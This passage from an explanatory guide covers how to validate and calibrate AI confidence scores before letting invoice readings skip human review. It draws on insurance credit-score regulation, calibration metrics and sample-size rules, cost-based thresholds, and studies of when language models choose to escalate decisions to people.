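An actuary usually prepares or supports the filing and has to follow professional standards. The US standard on modeling, ASOP No. 56, has applied since October 2020. Under it, actuaries should check that a model suits its intended purpose, understand its main limitations, and make a reasonable attempt to understand a model someone else built. An actuary who ignores the standards can face professional discipline. The analyst who picks a threshold for the invoice company probably doesn't have to follow any such standards.

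The standards do not require an actuary to know why a variable predicts costs. Under the 2005 version of ASOP No. 12, on classifying risks, actuaries had only to show that a characteristic was related to expected costs, not that it caused them. This matters for credit information because the FTC considered several explanations for its link with claims and found too little evidence to choose between them.

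### The Texas studies

The Texas legislature ordered the Texas Department of Insurance to find out whether credit scores predict claims and whether they affect some groups more than others. The department's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) used data from six insurance groups on about 2 million car and home policies, most of them issued in 2001. The department had the insurers' current models applied to archived credit records from that time, so it could test those models without waiting for new claims.

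It also had data on the race of individual policyholders, which earlier studies lacked. The data came from state driver records, which matched about 80% of the car policyholders and almost 60% of the home policyholders. The records did not identify Hispanic people separately, so the department used a list of surnames to identify them and acknowledged that it had probably misclassified some people. It had no data on individual incomes, so it used the median income for each ZIP code.

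Average scores were about 10% to 35% worse for Black policyholders than for white policyholders, and 5% to 25% worse for Hispanic policyholders. At one car insurer, Black drivers made up 13% of the drivers whose race was known, but about 33% of those in the lowest score band and 2% of those in the highest.

In January 2005, the state's insurance commissioner sent lawmakers the second part of the study (Montemayor, 2005). The department had used data from four car insurers and two home insurers to test whether the score added anything to the usual rating factors. The score was related to the number of claims in every case. The tenth of policyholders with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims experience of the tenth with the best, and the gap did not shrink after allowing for the other factors. For car liability insurance, the score was about as useful as territory or driving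 record.

Montemayor wrote that he had at first suspected that the score was a proxy for an unlawful factor, which would have given him grounds to ban it. He concluded that it was not. Texas law prohibited discrimination based on race, but it did not prohibit a rating factor with actuarial support merely because it affected racial groups unequally.

The test did not fully support this conclusion. The department's car model also included territory, age, class of driver and driving record, but not race, so a score that worked partly by acting as a proxy for race could have passed.

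In the first report, the price difference due to credit score alone was 11% at one insurer and 400% at another. The department noted that few customers may have faced these extremes. Still, evidence that a score predicts losses cannot justify both differences. The Texas Legislature requires the commissioner to set the allowable differences in rates due solely to credit scores. Montemayor had argued against a narrow limit, calling it a guess about what the public would accept.

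### The Federal Trade Commission study

The FTC tested more directly whether insurance scores stand in for race, in a study Congress ordered in 2003. Five companies with 27% of the car insurance market provided data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001, and the FTC added information on race, ethnicity and neighborhood income.

Insurers paid nearly twice as much in property damage claims for the tenth of customers with the lowest scores as for the tenth with the highest. The ratio was still 1.7 after the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors. Low scorers filed more claims, but their average claim was about the same size, except under comprehensive coverage, which includes theft.

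The FTC then looked for a proxy effect in three steps. It first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial, ethnic and income group. They generally did, so scores could not be only a proxy for group membership. Next, it checked whether claims differed between groups, because a proxy for group membership would help predict claims only if they did. Claims differed for most types of coverage. For example, insurers paid out 43% more in collision claims for African American customers than for non-Hispanic white customers with similar risk factors other than score.

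The last step was to add race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model and see how much of the score's effect disappeared. The table compares claims costs for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of customers.

| Coverage | Without race and income in the model | With race and income in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 2.20 times | 2.10 times |
| Collision | 2.03 times | 1.93 times |
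| Comprehensive | 1.95 times | 1.74 times |

The effect barely changed for property damage. The larger drop for comprehensive coverage may partly reflect the FTC's poor data on where thefts happen.

Using scores raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. When the FTC estimated the score's effect in a model that included race and income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The difference, 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 for Hispanics, is the proxy effect. An insurer that removed it would still charge both groups more on average than if it used no scores. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between groups, but it noted that this does not prove such a score is impossible.

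### Objections to the data

Consumer groups attacked the FTC study as soon as it appeared. Four of them, quoted in the Honolulu Advertiser, compared it to a study of smoking that used data selected by the tobacco industry. The comparison had some basis, because the five companies had originally supplied the data for a study that insurance trade associations had commissioned.

The FTC tried to address this by checking its results against CLUE, a database of claims from most major car insurers. For the same year, CLUE showed a broadly similar pattern, though a weaker one for bodily injury. In the following six months, the relationship between score and claims was much flatter for collision coverage and somewhat flatter for property damage. CLUE was not entirely independent either, since ChoicePoint owned it and also sold the score the FTC was testing. The Texas study is probably a better answer,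 because a regulator demanded the data from insurers and found a gap of similar size.

Neither study could include people without insurance, so the selective labels problem arises again. If insurers had already turned away the riskiest of the people with low scores, the relationship between score and risk in the data could differ from the one among everyone who applies.

The groups also objected that nobody had explained why credit history should affect driving claims. They argued that without an explanation, insurers could price policies by hair color (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator, called the study "simply advocacy for insurers". The FTC's defense was that the scores predicted claims, whatever the reason. More data would not settle this disagreement, because prediction is enough for an actuary but not for a driver with a clean record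 and a high premium. One FTC commissioner dissented and another wrote a separate concurring statement, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*.

Insurers were just as ready to question a study they disliked. Claims Journal (2005) reported that an insurers' association called the findings of the first Texas report "far from conclusive". That report showed the racial differences but did not yet include the full analysis of claims.

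### What regulators ask about AI in 2026

Regulators are now extending this kind of review from scores to AI in general. In December 2023 the NAIC published a model bulletin that asks insurers to keep a written program for governing their AI systems, including those they buy. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

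The NAIC has also been developing a questionnaire for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, despite complaints from the industry (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). NAIC meeting papers (2026) show a fifth draft ready for public comment in September and a plan to consider a final version in November. Regulators can choose whether to use the supplement and can change its questions to suit each examination.

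Under the draft, insurers would count their AI models in each part of the business, listing GLMs separately from generative or agentic models. For systems that affect consumers directly, they would report whether a person is in the loop, how they find and fix errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. They would also report whether the people who test a model are independent of those who developed it. These questions would be useful for the invoice company too, but the draft doesn't set a standard for acceptable answers.

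Colorado has tried to go further with a 2021 law that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, including credit scores, or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. A governance rule for life insurers took effect in November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Rules on testing have been harder to write, and a 2023 draft for life insurers was still not final by late 2025. Under that draft, insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compared approval rates and premiums between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, would have triggered further tests.

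Other states are still deciding what to require. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers for information on their use of AI and planned a public workshop (*California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, Insurance Journal, 2026). *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported in December that the proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions.

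### Why the model has to stay fixed

Insurance shows that outsiders can review a score before a company uses it and test it for unfair effects separately from accuracy. The separate test matters because an accurate score can still burden one group more than another. For the invoice company, that group might be small suppliers who wait longer for their money because the AI keeps sending their invoices to review.

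However, insurers had used these scores for about ten years before Texas and the FTC finished studying them, and the FTC published its results six years after the most recent policies in its main data. Such a slow review was tolerable because insurers could keep using the same formula, whereas a vendor can update a language model at any time.

A model's performance can also change while its version stays the same. At the NAIC meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on simulated cyberattacks. Giving the same models ten times the computing budget improved their performance by 59%, without retraining. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. The invoice company would therefore have to keep the prompt, settings, recalibration layer and threshold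 unchanged as well as the model, and test again if any of them changed.

It also needs the vendor's cooperation. Imsirovic advised insurers to decide in advance which changes should trigger a new review, and noted that the right to test a product and be told about important updates can be hard to get into a contract.

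## What tests should a confidence score pass before it is used?

Before letting outputs with confidence scores above a threshold skip review, an organization should check a fresh sample of them and confirm that few enough are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, it would need to check about 300 and find no errors. It should first run tests that take less work, to find out whether the score is worth that effort and whether a simple correction would improve it.

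### Deciding what counts as correct

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on its authors' experience of validating AI systems for financial institutions. It advises institutions to define correct, acceptable, incomplete and unsafe results before choosing any metrics. The invoice company might count a reading as correct only if the supplier, amount, currency, bank account and due date all match the original document exactly, but allow a misspelled street name. The company should write this definition down before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to excuse awkward errors later.

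A confidence score should also cover the same unit as the decision it informs. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that if a response contains four claims and only three are correct, a reader cannot tell from a single score which to trust. They therefore score each claim separately. This suits a clerk who corrects individual fields, but not software that pays whole invoices.

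Clerks should label the test invoices from the original documents without seeing the AI's reading, since people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. Two clerks should independently label some of the same invoices. If they disagree on 2%, the labels are too unreliable to show that the AI's error rate is below 1%, and a third person needs to settle the disagreements.

### Drawing and dividing the sample

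Payzun and colleagues argue that a good benchmark result is not enough to approve a system, because public tests may not reflect an institution's own documents, languages and rules. The invoice company should test its confidence score on invoices drawn at random from several weeks of its own traffic, including the end of a month. The thousands of invoices its clerks have already corrected all scored below 0.9, so the company can't use them to measure accuracy at higher scores.

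The company then needs separate sets of invoices for fitting a correction, choosing a threshold and running the final test, because a correction can look much better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports tests of Laya, a small open-weight decision model, on 1,065 synthetic questions with answers from another AI model. One correction method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four types of question, from 0.143 to zero on the cases used to fit it. On cases it had not seen, the ECE was 0.108.

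If labelled cases are scarce, the company can use cross-fitting. It divides the cases into five parts, fits the correction on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until it has applied a correction to every part. Similar cases should stay in the same part. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling brought the average ECE down to 0.073 when they divided the questions at random, but only to 0.099 when they held out one whole dataset at a time. For invoices, this means keeping all of a supplier's documents together, because a correction tested on a layout it was fitted on will look better than it is.

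### Plotting and measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the best place to start. The analyst groups the cases by score and plots each group's accuracy against its mean confidence. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

The number of cases at each point also matters, because models tend to state the same few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those questions. For models like these, a table of accuracy at each common value is more informative than one that uses ten equal-width groups.

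ECE summarizes the diagram in one number. The Brier score, which RLCR uses as a training penalty, measures overall quality when averaged over all cases:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here N is the number of cases, c_i is the confidence for case i, and y_i is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better for both measures. A misread invoice adds 0.96 to the Brier sum if its confidence was 0.98, but only 0.30 if its confidence was 0.55.

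The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Of the three scores for 1,000 invoices in the earlier table, the flat one and the corrected one both had an ECE of zero, although the flat one was useless. The Brier score is 0.160 for the flat one, 0.063 for the corrected one and 0.165 for the inflated one.

ECE can also miss errors that cancel out within a group. Suppose 500 invoices score 0.92 and 99% of them are right, while another 500 score 0.98 and only 91% are right. With ten equal-width groups, all 1,000 invoices fall between 0.9 and 1. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. With twenty groups, the same invoices split into two sets, each with a gap of 7 points, and ECE is 0.07.

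Khan and Misri found both problems in Laya. ECE was 0.073 for all the questions together, about half the average for the four question types. On questions with twelve options, Laya's mean confidence was 95% but its accuracy was 72%. On those with three to five options, it was underconfident by 5 points. The average ECE for the four types ranged from 0.133 with five groups to 0.156 with twenty. A company should therefore fix its grouping in advance and report ECE separately for each type of case. It should also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) calls the calibration gap, because ECE doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

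Even a perfectly calibrated score will usually have an ECE above zero in a finite sample. To see how much could be chance, an analyst can treat each score as the true probability of being right, randomly mark each case right or wrong with that probability, calculate ECE, and repeat this a few hundred times. In Khan and Misri's simulations, the 95th percentile of ECE was 0.052 for a type with 681 questions and 0.195 for one with 25. Laya's ECE of 0.154 on the smaller type was therefore no evidence of poor calibration.

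Every measure needs a confidence interval, which is commonly calculated with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. For invoices, the analyst should sample whole suppliers, keeping each supplier's invoices together, because errors on the same supplier's invoices tend to occur together.

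The precision of a discrimination estimate depends mostly on the number of errors in the sample. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.70 measured on 1,000 invoices has a margin of error of about 0.05 if the system got 100 of them wrong, and about 0.14 if it got only 10 wrong. A more accurate system therefore needs a larger sample to show that its scores can be used to identify its mistakes.

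### Recalibration and its limits

If the score ranks invoices well but its values are wrong, the company can recalibrate it. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. For a score p that an output is right, the new score is

p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. A T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. The analyst chooses the T that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable. For a model with several options, the same calculation raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

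Temperature scaling leaves a score of exactly 1 unchanged at any temperature, so it could not correct the scores for the 68% of answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100, or a score of 1.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, and merges neighbouring scores wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose a company has 200 labelled invoices at each of three scores, and 72% are right at 0.90, 88% at 0.95 and 84% at 0.98. The method changes 0.90 to 0.72 and merges the other two at 0.86. It can follow a more irregular pattern than temperature scaling, but it needs more labels and is more likely to fit noise. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled cases per question type to achieve a given reduction in expected calibration error, Platt scaling (a logistic regression on the score) needed 20, and isotonic regression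 needed 80. With several hundred cases per type, Platt scaling did best.

Applying the same correction to every type of question can make calibration worse. A single temperature raised Laya's overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because scores had to be much lower on the twelve-option questions and slightly higher on the others. Using a separate temperature for each question type reduced the ECE to 0.039. The invoice company might likewise need separate corrections for printed and handwritten invoices.

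None of these methods can tell apart two cases with the same score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, give the example of a model whose answers all score 0.8. Of these, 80% are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. ECE is zero, yet anyone who looked at the units could predict every mistake. They show that the expected Brier score has three parts:

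expected Brier score = unavoidable noise + information the score hides + error in the score's values

Recalibration can reduce only the last part. If the model had given every answer a score of 0.9, changing those scores to 0.8 would lower the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information. To reduce it, the company needs another input, such as a check of the bank account against the supplier's record.

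### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

Dey and colleagues built these ideas into RADAR, a procedure for repairing a score, deciding whether to adopt the repair, and looking for patterns in the errors that remain. The repair step is for an organization that has labels for its old cases but not its new ones. The organization trains a second model, called a probe, on the old cases to predict whether an answer is right. It then runs the probe on the new cases and uses isotonic regression to fit the original score to the probe's predictions.

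The researchers tested this method on two small language models in six settings, changing the difficulty, the task or the subject for each model. The method reduced squared error by 5% to 16% compared with isotonic regression fitted to the old labels. Using the probe's own predictions as the score worked better in all six settings, so a company that can run the probe on every case should consider doing that instead.

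An analyst decides whether to adopt a repaired score by making a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes part of it on each newly labelled case, betting that the repaired score will have a smaller squared error than the original. If the repair is no better, the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 5%. The analyst therefore adopts a repair only if the money reaches $20, or $20 times the number of repairs when comparing several.

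In 47,400 replays with different samples of labelled cases, the betting rule adopted a real improvement 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional statistical test. The researchers detected no harmful adoptions by the betting rule, but it often kept the original score when a better one was available. That caution is reasonable where a bad repair could release thousands of payments.

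A smaller squared error does not guarantee better decisions. In one of the tests, a repair lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the threshold of 0.90, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. After any repair, the company has to choose and test its threshold again.

### Laya: checking a vendor's score

Convai Innovations, which publishes Laya, also offers a version trained on four kinds of business case, including invoice processing. In that version's documentation (the model card), the company tells users to treat the confidence scores as uncalibrated. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) independently tested this version on 400 cases with five questions each, and set most of the analysis plan in advance.

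The published figures mostly held up. Accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.6% on the card, and ECE was 0.214, compared with 0.213. But Laya was underconfident, although the card's warnings suggested overconfidence. Its mean confidence was only 55%, well below its accuracy, so lowering the scores in response to the warnings would have worsened their calibration. The underconfidence came from the temperature settings supplied with the model, which were between 1.25 and 1.98 when the best value was 0.47.

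Nandakishore fitted that value on half the cases and tested it on the other half, where ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.037. AUROC rose only from 0.766 to 0.780, because the correction mostly changed the scores' values rather than their ranking. Because the original scores were underconfident, a threshold of 0.70 let through only 19% of decisions, with an error rate of 0.5%.

The rest of the plan worked less well. It called for isotonic regression, the correction method that best fitted the first half. On the second half, that method did worse than no correction on a standard measure of probability forecasts. The plan then used the same cases that were used to fit the correction to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%. The error rate was 9.2% on those cases and 14.0% on the new ones.

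Nandakishore attributed the miss to using the data twice. With a single temperature instead, a threshold chosen the same way gave a 10.0% error rate on the new cases. Another remedy was to require the upper confidence limit of the error rate, not just the estimate, to be below 10%. This gave a 10.1% error rate but let through only 53% of decisions.

Coverage was much lower for whole cases than for single questions. When all five answers in a case had to reach a threshold of 0.80, only 11 of 200 cases passed, and more than 10% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. A company that pays whole invoices should expect much lower coverage than a vendor's single-field figures suggest.

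A buyer should be cautious even about the good results. The answer key came from a language model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model, which missed a duplicate invoice in one example. Nandakishore also wrote 120 claims about new documents from the same four fields. Laya judged 62% of them correctly, and at every threshold that accepted any claims, its error rate was at least 10%. The test was small and written by one person, but it is a good reason for buyers to test Laya on their own documents before relying on it.

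### How many cases approval takes

Once the company has finalized the correction and the threshold, it needs a final test on cases it has not yet used. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance falls to 5% at 299 cases. A company that checks about 300 cases and finds no error can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If it finds errors, it needs more cases to reach the same conclusion.

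| Errors found | Cases needed to show under 5% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 126 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 155 | 775 | 7,750 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts checking. If it plans to check 300 invoices, finds one error and then continues to 475, it has given itself a second chance to pass, and its confidence is lower than 95%. A good system is more likely to pass with a larger sample. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the system has a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases and about a 46% chance of making three or fewer in 775.

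All these cases must come from above the threshold, because the company wants to know the error rate among invoices that clerks will not review. If it sampled 300 from all its invoices, only about 210 would score 0.9 or more, and finding no errors in those 210 would show only that the rate is below about 1.4%.

The invoice company's current system would fail quickly. One in ten of the invoices it pays without review is wrong, so the first 30 checked have a 96% chance of including an error. Even the full test of 300 invoices would take a clerk only 15 hours, at three minutes per invoice.

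The table assumes that errors are independent, but errors on invoices from the same supplier are often related. Sampling randomly over several weeks reduces the problem, and the company can increase the sample if a few suppliers dominate it. Even then, 300 cases provide little information about very rare errors, such as one fraudulent payment in 10,000, which need separate controls.

### Groups, languages and case types

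A confidence score can pass a test overall and still fail for a particular group. Khan and Misri found that, on questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic. A single correction for all questions of that type could not fix both errors.

Confidence scores can also distribute review unevenly. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested routing from small to larger language models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using three families of open-weight models and three tasks. They sent the larger model the half of the questions on which the small model's confidence was lowest. Across the nine combinations of model family and task, the gap in escalation rates between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points.

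English speakers lost the most on average. Only 44% of English questions reached the larger model, and English accuracy would have been 1.35 points higher if the same share of questions in every language had reached it. When the researchers tried equal shares, overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy without them in seven of the nine combinations.

The type of task mattered more. On topic classification, low confidence predicted fairly well which errors the larger model would correct, with an average AUROC of 0.71. On knowledge and reasoning questions, the average was 0.51, about the same as chance. Among the fifth of those answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong, depending on the model. The models all had at most 4 billion parameters, so the gaps may be smaller for larger ones.

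Equal quotas make sense when escalation gives a user access to a better model. They would work badly for the invoice company, because it might have to pay doubtful invoices in one language so that clerks could check sound ones in another. It would do better to measure coverage and the error rate above the threshold for each important language, document type and supplier size, and to have clerks keep checking invoices from any group that fails.

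Testing each group separately takes more labels. If a sample of 300 invoices includes 50 Polish ones and none is wrong, the company knows only that the Polish error rate is probably below 6%. To show that it is below 1%, the company needs about 300 Polish invoices, again with no errors. This may be impractical for small groups, in which case clerks can keep checking those invoices. A company that tests many groups should also expect a few to look unusual by chance, and should confirm each result on new cases before acting on it.

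### Rewording and repeated runs

If an invoice scores 0.88 on one run and 0.92 on the next, and the payment threshold is between those scores, whether the company pays it automatically depends on chance. The company can measure how often this happens by scoring each test invoice five times and counting how many invoices get scores on both sides of the threshold.

Repeating the same prompt may reveal little. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), three small open-weight models gave the same answer in all three calls on more than 99% of questions. Wording had a much larger effect. The researchers pushed back on answers in three different wordings and checked whether the models were consistent about changing them. Consistency fell as low as 60% for one model under one kind of misleading pressure.

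A confidence score also depends on how the prompt asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing in which wrong answers lose points. Confidence varied with the format, and the paper concludes that it is not a stable property of the model. Dai and Wang found that changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 made every model's confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The invoice company could test both scales, but it would then have to keep using the scale it validated.

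A score can be stable because it ignores the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a score that depended only on how hard each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. The paper also tested ten real methods on 11 language models. Most gave similar scores when the wording of a prompt or answer changed, but often failed to give different scores to answers with different meanings.

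The company needs no new labels to test whether a confidence score responds to errors. It takes invoices it has already read correctly, changes one digit in each extracted total, and scores the altered reading. If the score barely falls, it probably reflects how easy the invoice looks rather than whether the reading is right. This test works only with methods that can score an answer supplied to them.

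Another useful test is to remove essential evidence and check that confidence falls. When Nandakishore deleted the invoice from the invoice-processing cases, 49% of Laya's answers changed, accuracy fell to 48%, and mean confidence also fell. Reordering the options changed about 7% of answers. The equivalent tests for an invoice reader are removing a page, blurring the total and reordering the fields in the prompt.

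### When to validate again

A validation result applies to the whole system the company tested. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new language model, prompt template, document-search component, tool definition or safety filter as a controlled change. Each change should lead to new tests on cases the system previously handled correctly, known failures and high-risk situations. The same should apply to a new confidence scale. The company's business can also change, for example when it takes on suppliers in a new country or starts accepting photographs of invoices.

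Testing a new version on old labelled invoices can show that it is worse, but a good result isn't enough to approve it, because the company has probably used those invoices to make earlier decisions and they may not represent the invoices it receives now.

Suppose a new version raises the number of invoices above the threshold from 7,000 to 8,000 a day, and the original 7,000 all stay above it. Nobody has tested whether the other 1,000 are safe to pay without review, and they may well be the riskiest. A new random sample of 300 invoices above the threshold would include only about 38 of them. Even if all 38 were right, the error rate among the 1,000 could be as high as 8%. The company should therefore test the added invoices separately and keep sending them to clerks until they pass.

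## How should the threshold be set and the whole process approved?

An organization should let an AI output skip review when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a review. For example, if reviewing an invoice costs $4 and an error costs $80, the organization should pay the invoice automatically only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. The organization then has to approve the whole process, including the reviewers, because a good threshold achieves little if reviewers miss the errors in the cases they check. It should test the process on cases that nobody used to design it, then introduce it in stages or in a randomized trial.

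### The cost rule

Suppose an invoice reading has a probability p of being right. Paying it without review costs nothing if the reading is right, so the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of an error. A review costs the same either way. Paying is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a review

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $4 and an error costs $80, the threshold is 1 − 4/80, or 0.95. At p = 0.97, paying without review costs $2.40 on average, which is less than the $4 review. At p = 0.90, it costs $8 on average, twice as much as the review.

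*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold minimizes the expected cost if the score is perfectly calibrated. It also proves that if every score is too high or too low by the same amount, the cost rises with the size of that bias. For example, if every score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.95 works as a threshold of 0.90.

The invoice company's scores could be wrong by different amounts. Suppose each of the 7,000 invoices it pays each day gets one of only three scores, with mean confidence still 0.96 and accuracy still 90%.

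| Score | Invoices a day | Actually right | Wrong | Average cost of paying without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3,000 | 97% | 90 | $2.40 |
| 0.96 | 3,000 | 88% | 360 | $9.60 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 75% | 250 | $20.00 |

Only the invoices scored 0.98 are worth paying without review. The next table compares the daily cost of four policies, assuming for now that clerks catch every error.

| Policy | Paid without review | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
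|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay at a stated score of 0.9 or more | 7,000 | $56,000 | $12,000 | $68,000 |
| Pay at a stated score of 0.95 or more | 6,000 | $36,000 | $16,000 | $52,000 |
| Pay at a corrected score of 0.95 or more | 3,000 | $7,200 | $28,000 | $35,200 |

The company's current policy costs $28,000 a day more than having clerks check everything. A manager who trusted the scores would expect 280 errors and a bill of $34,400, and would think the system was saving money. Raising the threshold to 0.95 does not solve the problem, because the scores are still too high. Automation saves money only after the company corrects the scores, and then it saves just $4,800 a day.

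The rule applies to the invoices at each score, not to the average of everything paid. If 99% of 6,000 invoices and 75% of another 1,000 were right, the average would be 95.6%, which looks good enough. But the company would still lose $16 on each of the 1,000 by paying it instead of reviewing it.

### Unequal errors, imperfect reviewers and too few clerks

An average of $80 per error could combine many $20 corrections with a few $4,000 losses. An error that costs $20 justifies a threshold of 0.80, while one that costs $4,000 justifies 0.999. A single threshold of 0.95 would send too many small invoices to clerks and too few large ones. Confirming that 99.9% of large invoices are right would require checking about 3,000 of them without finding an error, so the company would do better to review every invoice above a fixed amount.

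Chatrath and colleagues suggest an additional limit for uses where some failures are much worse than others. One option is to limit conditional value at risk, which at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. An organization with 375 test cases would average only about four of them. They advise an organization with so few cases to conclude that it has too little evidence, rather than relax the limit.

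The basic rule also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If clerks catch only some of the errors they see, the threshold becomes

1 − cost of a review ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error)

The threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94 if clerks catch 80% of errors, and to about 0.93 if they also introduce an error into 1% of the correct readings. It falls because each review prevents less harm, so fewer invoices are worth reviewing. Clerks who caught only 5% of errors would prevent at most $4 of harm per $4 review, even on invoices that were certain to be wrong. A company with such clerks should fix its review process before adjusting its threshold.

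The best policy in the table needs 7,000 reviews a day. If the company has enough clerks for only 3,000, they should check the invoices with the largest expected losses, which depend on the amount at stake as well as the score. The company can also calculate what the shortage costs, which it would overlook if it set the threshold just to suit the number of clerks it has. Reviewing an invoice scored 0.90 saves $16 on average, after the cost of the review. If each review takes three minutes, one more clerk could check 160 of these invoices in an eight-hour day and save about $2,560.

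### Leaving the choice to the model

Some AI agents decide for themselves when to ask a person, without giving the company a score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, make this choice. The models had to predict recorded human decisions from five datasets: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a user rated higher, and whom a driver thought a self-driving car should save in an accident.

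Each model made a prediction, then received it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person. Most prompts included a hint about how reliable a simple rule was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half of its cases, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows how much an error would have to cost, relative to a review, to justify that threshold under the cost rule.

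| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error ÷ cost of a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None is high enough |

A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy. These thresholds are rough estimates because the researchers fitted straight lines to escalation rates that did not always fall steadily as accuracy rose, but the differences are still too large to ignore. In the invoice example, a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as a review. If the company let GPT-5-mini decide when to escalate, it would in effect be treating a wrong payment as only about twice as costly as a review. Switching from GPT-5-nano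 to GPT-5-mini would lower the company's threshold from 91% to 53% without anyone approving a new policy.

The researchers also removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points underconfident on loans and up to 27 points overconfident on toxic comments.

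Telling a model how bad errors are helps, though not reliably. Researchers told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting without escalating. They measured how often each model's choices were consistent with that threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
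| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
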